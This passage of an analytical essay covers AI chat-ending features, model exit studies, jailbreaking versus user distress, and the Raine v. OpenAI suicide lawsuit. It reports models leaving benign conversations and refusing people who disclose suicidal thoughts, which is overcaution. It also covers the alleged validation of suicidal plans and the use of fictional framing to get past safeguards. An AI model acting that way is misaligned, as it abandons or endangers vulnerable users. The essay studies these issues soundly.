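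The third premise is true of most users, who can open a new chat in seconds, but not of someone in danger, who may lose the only conversation they were willing to have. The welfare argument justifies only precautions that have little downside, so it implies an exception for people at risk.

### What models do when they can leave

Ensign, Fish and a third researcher studied when models would leave a conversation if they could. They tried three ways out: a tool the model could call, a phrase it could write, and a question after each reply about whether it wanted to continue. They had three openly available models reply to each user message in real chat logs, most of which came from conversations with other models.

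Models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates were too high because asking a model whether it wanted to continue produced false exits, and because models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies. Correcting for both problems lowered the range to between 0.06% and 7%.

Models also left many conversations that involved no cruelty. One model, Qwen, left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its answers. Models could also leave after messages in all capitals or mentions of mental health concerns or writer's block. They often left when the conversation contained GPT-4's stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," and the researchers don't know why. It is hard to see why that sentence would be distressing, and it seems at least as likely that the models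 had learned to associate refusals with conversations ending.

The method affected which conversations a model left as well as how many. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question, and that they matter anyway. That is a fair point about people, because everyone already believes they have preferences. For a model, consistency across methods would be one of the better signs that it has preferences at all, so inconsistency weakens the case that it does.

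To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 short prompts, most of them harmful requests. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones. Because each prompt is a single message, BailBench leaves out users who are abusive over a whole conversation, which is the situation Anthropic's feature is for.

Other researchers have nonetheless adopted it as a welfare measure. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes running all 1,630 prompts ten times on each version of a model, then asking the model whether it wanted to continue. The option to leave was always listed first, and Ensign and colleagues had found that the order of the options can strongly affect the answer. Comparisons between versions may still be informative because the order is the same for each, but readers shouldn't treat the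 rate of leaving as the share of conversations a model dislikes.

A cruder experiment spread online in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a project called the AI Torture Chamber, in which someone injected a small model on a laptop with a pattern linked to how language models represent pain. The model wrote that it felt as if it were drowning. This shows that the pattern influences what the model writes, which it would do whether or not anything felt pain.

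In all of these studies, a model's leaving is weak evidence that it experiences anything. A model that suffered under abuse would probably try to leave, but so would a model that felt nothing and had learned from human writing that people walk away from abuse, then been trained to refuse harmful requests. The studies do show that developers can give models a usable way to end conversations, and that without calibration, models end conversations that should continue.

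### Resisting pressure and not rewarding abuse

Two other arguments for ending abusive chats would hold even if models feel nothing.

One reason to end an abusive conversation is that a persistent user may eventually get a harmful answer. Safeguards work less reliably in very long conversations, and every further message is another try. If each try had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. After the conversation ends, the user has to start again without the pressure built up in earlier messages.

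Some of Ensign and colleagues' results support this. In two small Qwen models, jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits. They estimate that a jailbroken model would leave but not refuse in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. Exits might therefore stop some harmful conversations that refusals don't. But the gain is limited because the user can try again in a new chat.

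In its constitution, Anthropic instead aims to make Claude secure enough in its values that persistent pressure has little effect, and tells it that it "doesn't need to take the bait." A model this secure would rarely need to end a conversation to keep to its values. Anthropic concedes in the same document that its training methods are imperfect, which is a reason to let the model end conversations as well.

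The other argument for ending the chat is that giving in to abuse teaches people to be abusive. Ending the chat removes any reward for shouting, but for most users the model can do the same while still helping, by giving the same answer it would have given to a polite request.

Some people are cruel to a chatbot to watch it apologize or plead, much as some men phone a crisis line to hear a woman react. Any reply rewards them, so ending the conversation may be the only way to withhold what they want. SmarterArticles adds that a rule against cruelty could keep users from making a habit of it and protect the people they talk to later. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

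### Objections

**There may be nobody to protect.** Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Defenders of the feature can reply that their argument requires only a real possibility that AI is conscious, and that the precaution has almost no downside. That reply works against someone who puts the chance at 5%, but not against someone who thinks a computer program can't be conscious, though that person could still accept the feature to protect the assistant's safeguards.

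The precaution also has a drawback that this reply leaves out. A user who sees that Claude has left may conclude that they hurt it. A bully might benefit from thinking so, but someone who already believes that everyone leaves them could take it badly. Ensign and colleagues similarly worry that models that leave conversations about bodily functions could make people ashamed of something normal.

Ending a conversation will barely hinder a determined abuser, who can start a new chat with one click. Editing an earlier message is even easier, because it brings back most of the old conversation. *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* (Jackson, 2025) called the feature one of the strongest safety interventions in the chatbot industry, which seems much too strong given how easily users can get around it.

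But the weak barrier also makes the feature acceptable. A person who needs help can get back in as easily as a person who wants to be cruel, so closing the thread sets a limit without abandoning the user. The barrier may also be enough for someone acting on impulse, who has to stop and decide whether to start again. Ensign and colleagues suggest a firmer version, with a short timeout for the first offense and longer ones for later offenses. They also suggest leaving the chat open but letting the model stay silent until the user calms down or changes the subject. Silence keeps the history in place, unlike an account-wide timeout, which also shuts out a user whose situation gets worse while it lasts.

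**Ending a chat can discard signs of risk.** Suppose a woman mentions early in a chat that she has stopped taking her medication and given away her dog. She then insults Claude for an hour, and Claude ends the chat. She opens a new chat and asks a neutral question about sleep. If the product has no memory of earlier chats, Claude sees only that question.

Claude should have noticed those signs before closing the conversation, and the exception would then have applied. But they are easier to see in hindsight than after an hour of insults. A company could have a classifier reread the whole conversation before it is closed and keep it open if anything suggests danger. The company could also carry a warning into the user's next chat. Users might reasonably object to having a guess about their mental health stored, so the warning should expire quickly and only prompt Claude to ask how they are.

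The most serious of the four objections is that abuse may itself be a sign of distress. Claude may end a chat only after redirection has repeatedly failed. This safeguard may not protect people who are very drunk, frightened or desperate, because they may be unable to respond to redirection and look the same from the outside as people who refuse to.

Ensign and colleagues recorded models leaving conversations over mental health concerns and capital letters, which shows how badly an uncalibrated model could handle this. Claude's instructions are far stricter, but they still depend on the user having shown some sign of risk. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the tool instructions that Ensign and colleagues list mention asking the user directly about suicide before ending the conversation. Claude already has to give a warning, so it could ask then, as a crisis responder could before hanging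 up. If the user falsely answered yes, Claude would face only a few more minutes of abuse.

### Whether a chatbot should stop talking to a suicidal user

Anthropic's exception assumes that a person in danger is better off if Claude keeps talking. Some critics of chatbots believe the reverse. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, complain in their lawsuit against OpenAI that the chatbot never ended those conversations.

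There is a good case for ending the conversation. A chatbot can't visit anyone or send an ambulance. Its safeguards may weaken during the long, emotional conversations a suicidal person is likely to have, and a single bad reply could do great harm. A chatbot that is always available may also take the place of a friend or counselor who could have done more. On this view, the responsible course is to give a helpline number and end the chat, because nothing else will push the person to seek help from other people.

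The last step of the argument is weak because someone who loses the chatbot may call nobody instead of the helpline. Being cut off doesn't remove the shame or fear of the police that may have led them to confide in an AI. Because the cutoff comes right after they say they want to die, they may also learn not to say it again. No trials seem to have compared the two policies, and randomly cutting off suicidal people for a trial would be hard to justify.

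| Response | What the person still has | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop, and give a helpline number | Whatever help they are willing and able to contact | They contact nobody |
| Stay, without involving anyone else | An immediate reply at any hour | Safeguards fail over time, or the chatbot replaces people who could act |
| Stay while bringing in a human | The conversation, and a way to reach someone who can do more | The helpline is busy, or the person leaves because they fear what the human will do |

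The third response, bringing in a human, seems the best default because it keeps the person talking without relying on the chatbot alone. It fits Anthropic's stated aim for Claude to respond to such users with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. The mildest version of this response is a banner with a phone number, which is easy to ignore. An assistant can do more by asking who the person could call tonight, helping them write the first text, and staying until they say someone has answered. A company could also build a direct handover to a crisis line's chat, made only with the user's consent.

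Alerting someone without the user's consent is a much more serious step. A classifier is too unreliable to trigger an alert on its own, since it also flags novelists and people worried about a friend. Such alerts would also frighten away people who came to the chatbot so they could talk without anyone else being told.

The critics are right that some things should stop. An assistant should refuse to give a suicidal person dangerous information, however long they plead, and should stop role-play that romanticizes death. It can do both without ending the conversation. If the company's checks show that the model's replies have become harmful, that model should stop replying. Even then, the company shouldn't just cut off the chat. It could switch the person to a more reliable model or to a fixed message that connects them with a crisis line.

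### A user who shows risk after the chat has closed

Suppose a man insults Claude for an hour, ignoring several attempts at redirection and a warning. Nothing he writes suggests that he is in danger, and Claude closes the chat, as its instructions allow. Two minutes later, he wants to write that none of it matters because he won't be here tomorrow.

If he writes this in a new chat, the exception protects him. Claude should ask what he means and stay in the conversation, whatever he said an hour ago in the earlier chat, which it may not know about. If he instead edits a message in the earlier chat, Claude sees the new message and the history before it. Editing is probably better for him because it gives Claude that context.

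When Anthropic announced that Claude could end chats, it published a screenshot of a closed chat with a notice that Claude had ended it and two buttons, "Start new chat" and "Give feedback." An angry user may well press "Give feedback," and if he types his message into the form, a human might not read it for days. A classifier should therefore screen these forms immediately and show him crisis contacts if he seems to be in danger.

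He might also just close the laptop. No rule about when to end chats can help him then, because he showed no sign of risk before the chat ended. Two easy changes would improve his chances. Claude could have asked him about suicide in its warning, and the notice on the closed chat could include a helpline number and a reminder that he can come back at any time.

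## How jailbreaking differs from behavior driven by distress

Jailbreaking is a deliberate attempt to get round an AI system's safeguards, while distress is a state the user is in. Either can occur with or without the other, so evidence of one doesn't establish whether the other is present.

| User | In distress? | Jailbreaking? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user | No | No | A student wants help with an essay on how newspapers should report suicide |
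| Distressed user | Yes | No | A woman writes that she can't see a reason to get up tomorrow |
| Attacker | No | Yes | A man invents a cover story to get information he could use to hurt someone |
| Person at risk who gets round a safeguard | Yes | Yes | A man who wants to die says his questions are for a novel |

People tend to overlook the last combination because they assume that only one of the two descriptions can be true. A safety team that spots the man's false cover story may classify him as an attacker and stop thinking about his safety. His sister, who knows he was suicidal, may find it hard to believe that he was deceiving anyone.

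A harmful reply doesn't prove that the user was jailbreaking. If a woman writes for six hours about wanting to die and then gets a dangerous answer, a safeguard has failed, but she hasn't jailbroken anything, because she wasn't trying to get around it.

Distress is also broader than suicide risk. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, researchers had a language model review transcripts from an AI therapist called Ash and told it to separate people who were upset from people who might hurt themselves. They warned that being flagged can be jarring for someone who isn't suicidal, but that people may also deny or play down a real risk.

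### When a safeguard treats distress as an attack

Models can mistake disclosures of distress for harmful requests. A model should usually refuse a request for dangerous information, but some models also refuse to engage with people who say they want to die but haven't asked for such information.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or deflected 21–28% of posts, depending on the dataset, compared with 10–19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3–7% for GPT-4o-mini. The other five models rarely refused or deflected.

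To find out why, the researchers examined the internal workings of six models. A model turns each message into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is called a "refusal direction." The further a message's numbers lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

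The researchers left suicide and self-harm out of the requests they used to find this direction, yet it predicted which suicidal posts would be refused by the two models that refused most often. Given one refused post and one answered post, it ranked the refused one higher 73–90% of the time for Phi-4-mini and 88–93% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. When they removed the direction from the models' calculations, explicit refusals of these posts almost disappeared.

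So a mechanism that helps these models reject harmful requests also leads them to turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Goel and colleagues add that this finding doesn't show that the models interpret a disclosure as a harmful request.

In five of six comparisons, removing the refusals increased the share of replies with at least one fault, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. For Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts, the share rose from 45% to 71%.

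Telling the models which signs of suicidal thinking a post contained wasn't enough either. On the Reddit posts, these labels significantly increased the share of faulty replies in four of the eight models and reduced it in none. A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It covered how to acknowledge what the person had said, check on immediate safety and connect them with support. With both the labels and the protocol, faulty replies to the Reddit posts fell from 18–64%, depending on the model, to 2–3%.

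The improvement is large, but another language model graded the replies, using a scheme that some of the same researchers had developed. The protocol may partly have taught the models to meet the grading criteria. The study also can't show whether the replies would have helped anyone. Even so, it suggests that a model can recognize distress and still respond badly to it.

### Feigned distress and hidden distress

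Users can mislead a system about whether they are in distress. An attacker may feign distress, hoping that a model trained to be gentle with people in crisis will be less likely to refuse. A person at risk may hide distress by saying that a question is for a story or a class. The same happens on crisis lines, where some abusive callers say they are suicidal to keep a counselor talking, and some suicidal callers say they were only joking.

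Shame and fear of the police already give people at risk reasons to hide their distress. A system that refuses to engage whenever someone mentions suicide gives them another.

A user who says his question about suicide is for a novel may be telling the truth and still be in danger. Many people write novels about suicide, and some do so because they are considering it themselves. His explanation doesn't show whether he is at risk, which is the most important information for the system to have.

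Nobody seems to have measured how common either pretense is. People who lie to a chatbot about who they are don't always mean harm. Fortune (2025) described a study in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as vulnerable users, in this case 13-year-olds, to test a safeguard.

When an attacker feigns distress, offering sympathy and a helpline number does little damage, but also relaxing the rules on information is dangerous. When a user hides real distress, the system may give dangerous information to the person most likely to be hurt by it, without asking how they are.

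### Four signs of intent and their exceptions

Users can misstate their purpose, so a system might look at their behavior instead. Four signs seem promising, but each can be misleading.

An attacker wants particular forbidden content, whereas someone in distress often wants a person to listen or a reason to hold on. But a person at risk may also badly want a particular piece of information, and can look like an attacker by ignoring every invitation to talk and asking for it repeatedly. That person may still want someone to step in. Adam Raine's parents allege that he sought information about suicide from ChatGPT and also wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him. An attacker may also chat pleasantly for an hour to make the eventual request seem natural.

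How a user responds to a refusal can also help distinguish jailbreaking from distress. An attacker tends to repeat the request with a different story, while a distressed person is more likely to keep the same story but drift between subjects. However, a novelist whose honest question is refused will probably explain it differently and try again, and so may someone who is desperate. Often there is no earlier attempt to compare. In the 2023 conversations that Zeng, Hasan and He analyzed, jailbreaking was most common in the opening message.

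A user's response to an offer of help doesn't reliably show whether they are in distress or attacking the system. Half of the frequent callers in Mishara and Côté's US sample rejected every suggestion a counselor made. Some people have already tried what the system recommends. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarizes a court filing in which OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. An attacker can also thank the system for the helpline number and then continue the attack.

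The user's reaction also depends on how the system makes the offer. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested one model, OLMo-2-32b, on messages suggesting suicide risk. The model invited the user to keep talking about 20% of the time after a message about hopelessness and 5% of the time after one about past self-injury, though both estimates are very uncertain. After seven turns, it was only 16% as likely to invite the user to keep talking as it was on the first. A user who becomes curt in a conversation like that may just be responding to a model that has stopped inviting them to talk.

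The last sign is the user's history across chats, which can help but can also mislead. Months of attempts to extract forbidden content suggest an attacker, while a long period of low mood suggests someone in danger. But a professional tester who has spent a year jailbreaking models can become suicidal, and his record would lead the system to treat a real crisis as another test. Other people at risk may have only asked for homework help before. Some people also share an account with a relative, and many assistants can't see earlier chats at all.

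Combining several signs helps less than expected, because they can all mislead for the same reason. Suppose a desperate woman asks for forbidden information, rephrases the request after a refusal and ignores the helpline number. Her desperation explains all three signs of an attack. A system that counted them as independent evidence would be far too confident that she was attacking it. It would also repeat the clinician's mistake of inferring intent from effect.

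### What models can learn from a longer conversation

Longer stretches of a conversation generally give better evidence of risk. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on Chinese group chats, showing them a growing share of each chat. With only 30% of a chat, the models could easily tell when there was no risk, for example when someone had used an alarming word innocently. They needed more context to recognize low mood and suicidal thoughts. They did poorly on the most serious category, suicide attempts, until they had seen most of the chat.

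This is a problem for any system that sorts users by their first few messages, because those messages may reveal least about the people in most danger. The pattern may be weaker in private conversations with an assistant, which differ from group chats. In the study, models with similar overall accuracy were good at recognizing different things, so a developer who looks only at the average score could choose a model that misses the most urgent cases.

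An assistant can't wait until a conversation ends to decide how to reply. Its safeguards may also weaken as the conversation goes on, so by the time it has good grounds to think that someone is in danger, it may be less likely to respond safely.

Many tests avoid this difficulty by using single messages, including those by Goel and colleagues and those in another study of chatbots and suicide that Fortune covered in August 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

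Longer tests still won't show whether a model can detect a pretense unless the researchers know the truth about the user. Labels usually come from the text itself. In Goel and colleagues' study, for example, the labels on the Reddit posts describe themes in the writing rather than anyone's clinical condition. A model could match such labels perfectly and still miss any pretense the labelers missed.

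A study of feigned distress could avoid this problem by asking volunteers to act out an assigned purpose. The same experiment seems much harder to run on hidden distress, because researchers would have to ask suicidal people to deceive a chatbot. Past conversations might help if the users consented and later explained what they had really wanted, but the sample would leave out people who had died or refused to take part.

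### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known dispute about a person at risk allegedly getting around a safeguard concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, about four months later, on August 26, 2025. The claims below are allegations from their complaint, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

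According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and came to confide in it over the following months. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and blame features of GPT-4o, including its memory of personal details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability.

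According to the lawsuit, as reported in a second Fortune (2025) article, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. ChatGPT's count may be less damning than it sounds, because a reply that names a suicide helpline presumably counts as a mention. The 377 messages matter more because, if the figure is right, OpenAI's software repeatedly detected the subject while the conversations continued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports a related allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

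OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

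OpenAI also argued that Adam's harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer. It pointed to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said he had got round its safeguards by claiming a fictional or academic purpose. It noted that users under 18 need a parent's consent, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*.

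OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the parents had quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. A December update said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, so the public can't yet read everything the two sides base their accounts on.

The Decoder reports that the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that Edelson, in his reply, also objected to changes OpenAI had made to its *Model Spec* and said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

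### Where the case stood in late 2026

In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others for joint handling, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them.

Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over by August, when he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a trial date for the Raines' case or any ruling on the misuse defense.

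A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says it provides a service, which would exempt it from that standard.

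Courts may not need to decide whether chatbots in general are products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes two cases in which judges instead asked whether particular features worked like the parts of a traditional product. Under that approach, a court can consider a chatbot's warnings and safeguards, and whether its maker could have foreseen the misuse.

### "He broke the rules, so the safeguard did its part"

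OpenAI has not put its defense in these words, but many people would draw this moral from it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI's rules forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
2. Adam broke the rules and hid his purpose to get round the safeguards.
3. When he didn't hide it, the safeguards worked and directed him to help.
4. So he received harmful replies only because he had broken the rules.
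5. A safeguard has done its part if it protects people who follow the rules.
6. So the safeguard did its part.

Statement 1 is true, but the rule can't do much by itself. A person who is thinking about suicide at night is unlikely to consult the usage policies, and nobody expects the policies to change their mind. Users can learn from the rule what OpenAI doesn't want, but the safeguard has to prevent it.

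Statement 2 may well be partly true. If Adam said that his questions were for fiction or study when they were about himself, he was jailbreaking in the ordinary sense of the word. His parents' complaint doesn't require them to deny this. According to eMarketer, the Raines say in their lawsuit that simple role-play as a fictional character could get past ChatGPT's protections. Adam could have been both a user who got around a safeguard, as OpenAI describes him, and a boy in distress, as his parents do.

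The evidence for statement 3 is the figure of more than 100 directions to seek help, which would show that the safeguards often had some effect. But a single reply can recommend a helpline and also contain dangerous information, and the Raines allege that some replies did both. The number of recommendations therefore can't show that the safeguards worked. To determine that, someone would have to read the rest of those replies, as well as ChatGPT's replies that didn't recommend seeking help.

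The transcripts could show whether Statement 4 is true. If every harmful reply followed a claim of fiction or study, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. But the complaint quotes an exchange in which Adam allegedly told ChatGPT what he was really doing, and ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking and continued the conversation. If that is accurate, the safeguard failed when he wasn't hiding anything.

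Other cases in the group may test this more directly. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, alleges that his son expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. Asking that doesn't require getting around a safeguard, so if the allegation is true, a misuse defense would have to rest on the rule against using ChatGPT for suicide.

Statement 5 is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone who uses ChatGPT to plan a suicide breaks OpenAI's rule against it. If breaking the rule ended the company's responsibility, the safeguard would have to protect only people who were not planning suicide, and they don't need it.

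A safeguard for suicidal people has to expect suicidal users, who often conceal their intentions. They lie to friends and doctors, sometimes because they don't want anyone to stop them. *Beyond Simulations* considered denial common enough to warn its reviewing model about it. OpenAI's rule is also evidence that the company foresaw the general danger, since there is little reason to forbid something that nobody would try. "Unforeseeable" is only one of the kinds of misuse OpenAI lists, so its legal defense doesn't depend on that word alone, but it is hard to see how the word could apply to a suicidal user as such.

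Blaming the user for getting around a safeguard works better as an argument when the user is an attacker than when the user is in distress. A man who jailbreaks a model to learn how to hurt his neighbor can hardly complain afterward that the safeguard should have stopped him, but his neighbor can, because the safeguard was there to protect the neighbor. A suicidal person who gets around a safeguard is also the person it was supposed to protect, so blaming them for breaking the rule doesn't show that they were adequately protected.

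A more defensible version of OpenAI's position is that no safeguard can stop everyone. A pool fence isn't defective just because a determined teenager gets over it with a ladder. On this view, a safeguard should be judged by how much effort it took to get past it and whether the company could reasonably have made that harder. This standard is fair, but it doesn't obviously favor OpenAI. The Raines say that a simple fictional frame was enough to get past the safeguards. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight US states that sued the company in October 2026 also complain that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

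Whether a system should accept a user's explanation also depends on the information it already has about him. Suppose a stranger opens a new chat and asks one question for a crime novel, with no other sign of trouble. If the model treats the question as research and answers in general terms, it has made an understandable mistake if he turns out to be suicidal. But if he has been writing about wanting to die for three months on the same account, and the product's memory includes those messages, a sudden claim that he is writing a novel should count for very little. The Raines describe something much closer to the second case. They blame ChatGPT's memory for deepening Adam's attachment, but that memory could also have helped it recognize a cover story.

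OpenAI emphasizes Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. If he had been at high risk for years, it is harder to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, and a court may have to consider that when it decides what caused his death. But his history doesn't make the safeguard any better, and if OpenAI is right about it, Adam was the kind of user the safeguard was meant to protect.

The misuse defense would be strongest against a user who had to work hard to get around a good safeguard. For example, a model might notice signs of risk, ask about them, refuse dangerous information however the request is framed, and keep offering to bring in a person. A suicidal user then spends a week finding an obscure technical flaw and gets the information anyway. His family could still ask why the company didn't notice a week of attempts by someone it had reason to think was in danger, but they would find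 it much harder to argue that the company had ignored obvious risks.

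## How to respond when intent is unknown

When a user asks about suicide "for a novel", a model usually can't find out whether the novel exists. It has to reply anyway, and any policy it follows will be wrong for some users. The sensible way to choose a policy is to estimate how many people each mistake would affect, and how badly.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI assistant for dangerous details about suicide and say they are for fiction. Of these people, 2% are at risk. A classifier flags 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented.

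| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A flag raises the chance that a user is at risk from 2% to about 25%, so about three in four flags are wrong. Without a flag, the chance falls to 0.4%, but the unflagged group includes 40 people in danger, probably the ones who hid it best.

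A more sensitive classifier that caught 95% of those at risk and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would miss only 10 people, but just one in eleven of its flags would be right. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company faces the same trade-off and has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The harm of a false flag depends on what the company does next. If it wrongly flags 490 people, showing a banner gives them a notice they didn't need, alerting a friend of each person frightens those friends, and closing the accounts takes away a service people were using properly. A company therefore needs much better evidence to close an account than to show a banner.

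### Three policies on the same numbers

Suppose the assistant always withholds the detail from the 650 flagged users and offers them support. It could treat the other 9,350 in three ways:

- Treat them as attackers and close the chat.
- Believe the stated purpose and answer.
- Withhold the dangerous detail, offer support and keep helping with the rest.

| Policy for unflagged users | At-risk people who get the detail | At-risk people with no offer of support | Others who don't get the detail | Others offered support they don't need |
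| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the chat | 0 | 40 | 9,800 | 490 |
| Answer | 40 | 40 | 490 | 490 |
| Withhold and support | 0 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Closing the chat keeps the detail from everyone, but so does withholding it. Closing adds protection only against people who would have kept pushing in the same chat, and they can usually open a new one. An assistant that closes the chat also cuts off 40 people in danger just after they have raised the subject of suicide, and accuses thousands of writers of something they didn't do.

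Answering gives 9,310 people who are not at risk what they asked for, about 233 for every at-risk person who gets the detail. Answering would therefore be better only if the harm to one person at risk were less than 233 times the benefit to one writer. The benefit is a more accurate paragraph, and the harm may be death. If even one in 100 of the at-risk people who received the detail died because of it, there would be one death for every 25,000 requests. The true total would be worse, because some of the 9,310 may want to hurt somebody else.

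The third policy is best in this case because the dangerous detail is equally harmful whatever the user's motive. A novelist who wants it for a book is less likely to act on it, but anyone who gives the same reason could use the same answer to do harm.

Answering does less harm when people can find the information elsewhere, but searching takes time, during which they may change their mind or somebody may interrupt them. An assistant can also tailor its answer to the user's circumstances and fill in whatever they are missing.

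The calculation comes out differently for information that is mostly harmless or that protects people. A writer may want to know what happens on a psychiatric ward or what a worried sister might notice. Withholding that would annoy 9,800 people and protect nobody, so the policy should apply only to the dangerous detail. Some people also need dangerous-sounding information to save a life. If a toddler has swallowed something from the medicine cabinet, the system should immediately tell the parent to call poison control or an ambulance, because the people who answer can ask about the child and give specific advice.

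### What the third policy costs

Novelists lose the least when a system withholds usable details of a suicide method, because a scene seldom needs them. They may still feel insulted when a tool that helps with murder mysteries becomes cautious about their book. Explaining that everyone gets the same answer helps a little.

Researchers can lose more, because someone who studies poisonings or designs prevention programs may need precise figures that a general overview doesn't include. They can often turn to journals and colleagues, and a company could offer a separate service to researchers whose work it has checked. But a student or a researcher at a small charity may have none of these options.

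Offering support can also do harm. If a woman is writing about her brother years after he died by suicide, an assistant that puts a helpline number in every reply treats her grief as a symptom. Some people who have recovered from a crisis will resent being treated as ill again, and may stop telling the assistant about their past. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that restrictions made ChatGPT less useful to people without mental health problems, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

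An assistant can reduce this downside by making the offer once, in a sentence, and then continuing with the task. It should raise the subject again only if there is a new reason for concern.

### Training that scores the answer

To follow the third policy, a model has to withhold one detail and still help with the rest of the request. Older safety training was poor at this because it taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. The model fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

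OpenAI introduced an alternative called "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model first learns from examples to choose one of three responses:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, if the content is restricted but not forbidden
- a polite refusal with a short reason and alternatives, if it can't safely help even in part

In the next stage of training, the model writes replies to safety-related prompts, and each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal.

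Suppose the novelist's request produces three replies, with invented scores. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that offers help with the scene scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the third reply.

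One weakness of the formula is that helpfulness can make up for a small safety violation. A reply that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7 and beat the fully safe reply. The method therefore depends on the grader giving a safety score close to zero to any reply with even a little dangerous detail.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's replies were safe more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points when it was malicious. The two models differ in many other ways, so a comparison of two models that were matched except for safe completions is better evidence. In that comparison, safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and made little difference on others, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts.

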